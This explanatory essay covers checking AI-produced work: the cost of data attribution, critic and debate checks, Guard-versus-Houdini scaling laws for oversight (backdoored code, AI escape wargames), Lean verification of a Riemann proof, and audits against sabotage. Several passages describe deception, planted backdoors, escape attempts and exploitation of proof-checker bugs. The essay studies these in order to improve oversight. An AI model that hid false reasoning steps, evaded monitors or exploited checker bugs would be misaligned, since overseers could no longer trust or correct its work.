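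*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the compute needed for gradient-based methods grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate documents. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a related method grows roughly in proportion to model size. If the number of documents and the model size both grow tenfold, the compute needed grows about a hundredfold. Training compute grows in much the same way, so a developer with enough compute to train a larger model may also have enough to trace its outputs.

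Tracing in a smaller model can save money. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues used a 160-million-parameter model to find tokens that taught toxic language. Suppressing such tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues argue that tracing should have to outperform cheaper ways of selecting data on the same total budget, including the cost of scoring the data and inspecting the results.

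A critic takes two model calls, one for the critique and one for the verdict. A debate with two debaters and three rounds takes seven. In each call, the model reads the report and any earlier statements. For a 10,000-token report and 500-token statements, the models would read 20,500 tokens with a critic and 80,500 in a debate, about four times as many.

| Check | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
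| Reference lookup | A few database queries per reference | Anyone with the output |
| Support check | A download and a model call per claim and source | Anyone who can open the source |
| Influence scores | A gradient for every training example, then a search for each output | Anyone with the weights and training data, usually only the developer |
| Critic | Two model calls | Anyone with the output and a capable critic |
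| Debate | Seven model calls for three rounds | Anyone with the output and two capable debaters |

The hospital manager could therefore run every check on a commercial product except influence scores. But if she had to judge each debate herself, her time would soon limit how many she could judge.

Software developers already have this problem. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. The amount of code from the median regular contributor rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on other changes. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover different sets of changes. Fewer comments per line could also mean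 that the code had fewer problems.

### When the system is stronger than its reviewer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo score for each role, like the ratings that predict results in chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

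p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, and 1 time in 11 (about 9%) when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They proposed that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when the model can't improve any further.

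One study fitted lines to the results of four games and used the lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
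| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improved, Houdinis barely did | 9.4% |

The predictions don't show that debate can handle a gap of this size. Debate looks best, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

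They also assume *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, a Guard might be 400 points ahead of a Houdini of the same general ability, with each point of general ability adding one point of skill in either role. A Houdini with 400 more points of general ability would cancel the Guard's advantage, so one step of oversight would succeed 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each Guard would be 200 points ahead and win 76% of the time, so both would win about 58% of the time (0.76²). Three steps would lower this to about 56%. The percentages in the table already use the best number of steps for each game.

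The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model can be a trusted Guard once oversight of it has succeeded. Shared blind spots would make the chain weaker than predicted. The predictions also extrapolate from trend lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier.

The games are simplified. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and they did not train any model against its Guard, although such training can make a judge less reliable. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models. The 10.0% may therefore reflect programming skill more than skill at deception. Bodkin and colleagues report that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like debate in production.

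### Does a record stay easy to check?

A reviewer with a reliable outside record may not need to be as capable as the AI system that wrote the report. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI report that said the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Anyone can compare the two dates, however capable the system is. The same applies to a misquoted sentence or a hash that does not match, as long as the system cannot change the record.

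Some source checks become harder. Larger models may answer from memory more often while citing passages that agree with the answer, and detectors will have fewer differences to detect if machine writing becomes more like human writing. Judging whether sources support a claim is also harder when the claim depends on a subtle inference.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, instructs its AI judge to respect every condition, date and denominator in the source. The judge may combine evidence from several sources, but it must not fill in a missing premise.

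Suppose the manager's hospital has 200 heart failure admissions a year, and the report concludes that the treatment would prevent 62 of them. It cites a trial in which admissions fell by 31%, and the arithmetic is right. But the trial included only patients over 75, who account for 120 of the hospital's 200 admissions. The evidence supports about 37 fewer admissions. A larger figure depends on the unstated assumption that the treatment also works in younger patients. The trial and the hospital's count are both accurate, so the judge has to notice that they cover different groups of patients.

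A more capable AI system can connect more sources through longer chains of reasoning, which gives a deceptive system more places to hide a false step. A reviewer who traces the sources can still confirm each quoted figure, but judging the argument becomes as hard as it is in direct inspection.

### Checking a result that no source contains

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof's code, but no paper. Nobody could check the result against an earlier source, and the code runs to 17 million lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read it.

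The code is in Lean, a language for writing *formal proofs*. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that checking a formal proof means testing it exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this. It tests only whether each step follows the rules, so a flawed proof by a far more capable author is no more likely to pass than anyone else's.

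In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release. They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
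4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks.

The communities used several checkers because a bug in one could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He created con-leche, the fastest of the checkers, which has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of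 the Riemann proof that malicious code in the original files could not affect.

A proof checker cannot detect whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore has no valid proof. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

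For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short. It says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = ½,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published work that included a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof. As the German news site KIberblick points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), Alpöge therefore could not word the statement to suit his proof. This part of the check was a form of source tracing, since reviewers matched the statement to one that experts had already vetted. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official copies.

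Other statements take much more human work to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of 26 exceptional groups on the list. He also notes that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

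Most claims cannot be fully formalized. Lean could confirm the arithmetic in the hospital report, but not the admission counts or the treatment's effect.

For a new experimental result, a reviewer can at least trace the claim to a record of the experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. A log could show whether a system had reported its only experiment or the best of fifty. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the experiment was well designed.

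### Do people still understand the work?

Lean's kernel can accept a proof that nobody understands. Five days after the Riemann proof was released, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete human explanation. Mathematicians can wait for an explanation because they already know the proof is valid. A company whose AI systems write the code for training their successors has no comparable checker for that code.

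In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits* for such companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model learns, and call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible would have to explain the work's design, behavior and results without help from AI. At least one of them would have to understand each important part. They wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they understood the parts they couldn't explain.

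If a share f of the company's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 25% of a company's code changes are bad, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of selecting at least one of them. If 5% are bad, it takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed barely changes as the company produces more, so auditing could keep up. But if only one of 10,000 changes contained sabotage, 17 random audits would have less than a 0.2% chance of selecting it. Auditors could improve the odds by looking for warning signs, such as code that people had barely reviewed.

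A team that understands its work can still be wrong about whether it is safe. Contributors might study just before the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for income might hesitate to fail the company. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving short notice and having independent oversight of the auditors to reduce these risks, but had not yet tested the audits at an AI company.

The auditors would also need to be experts in the work. If AI-produced research became too difficult for anyone to explain, every honest audit would fail, and the company would have to stop using that research or lower the standard.
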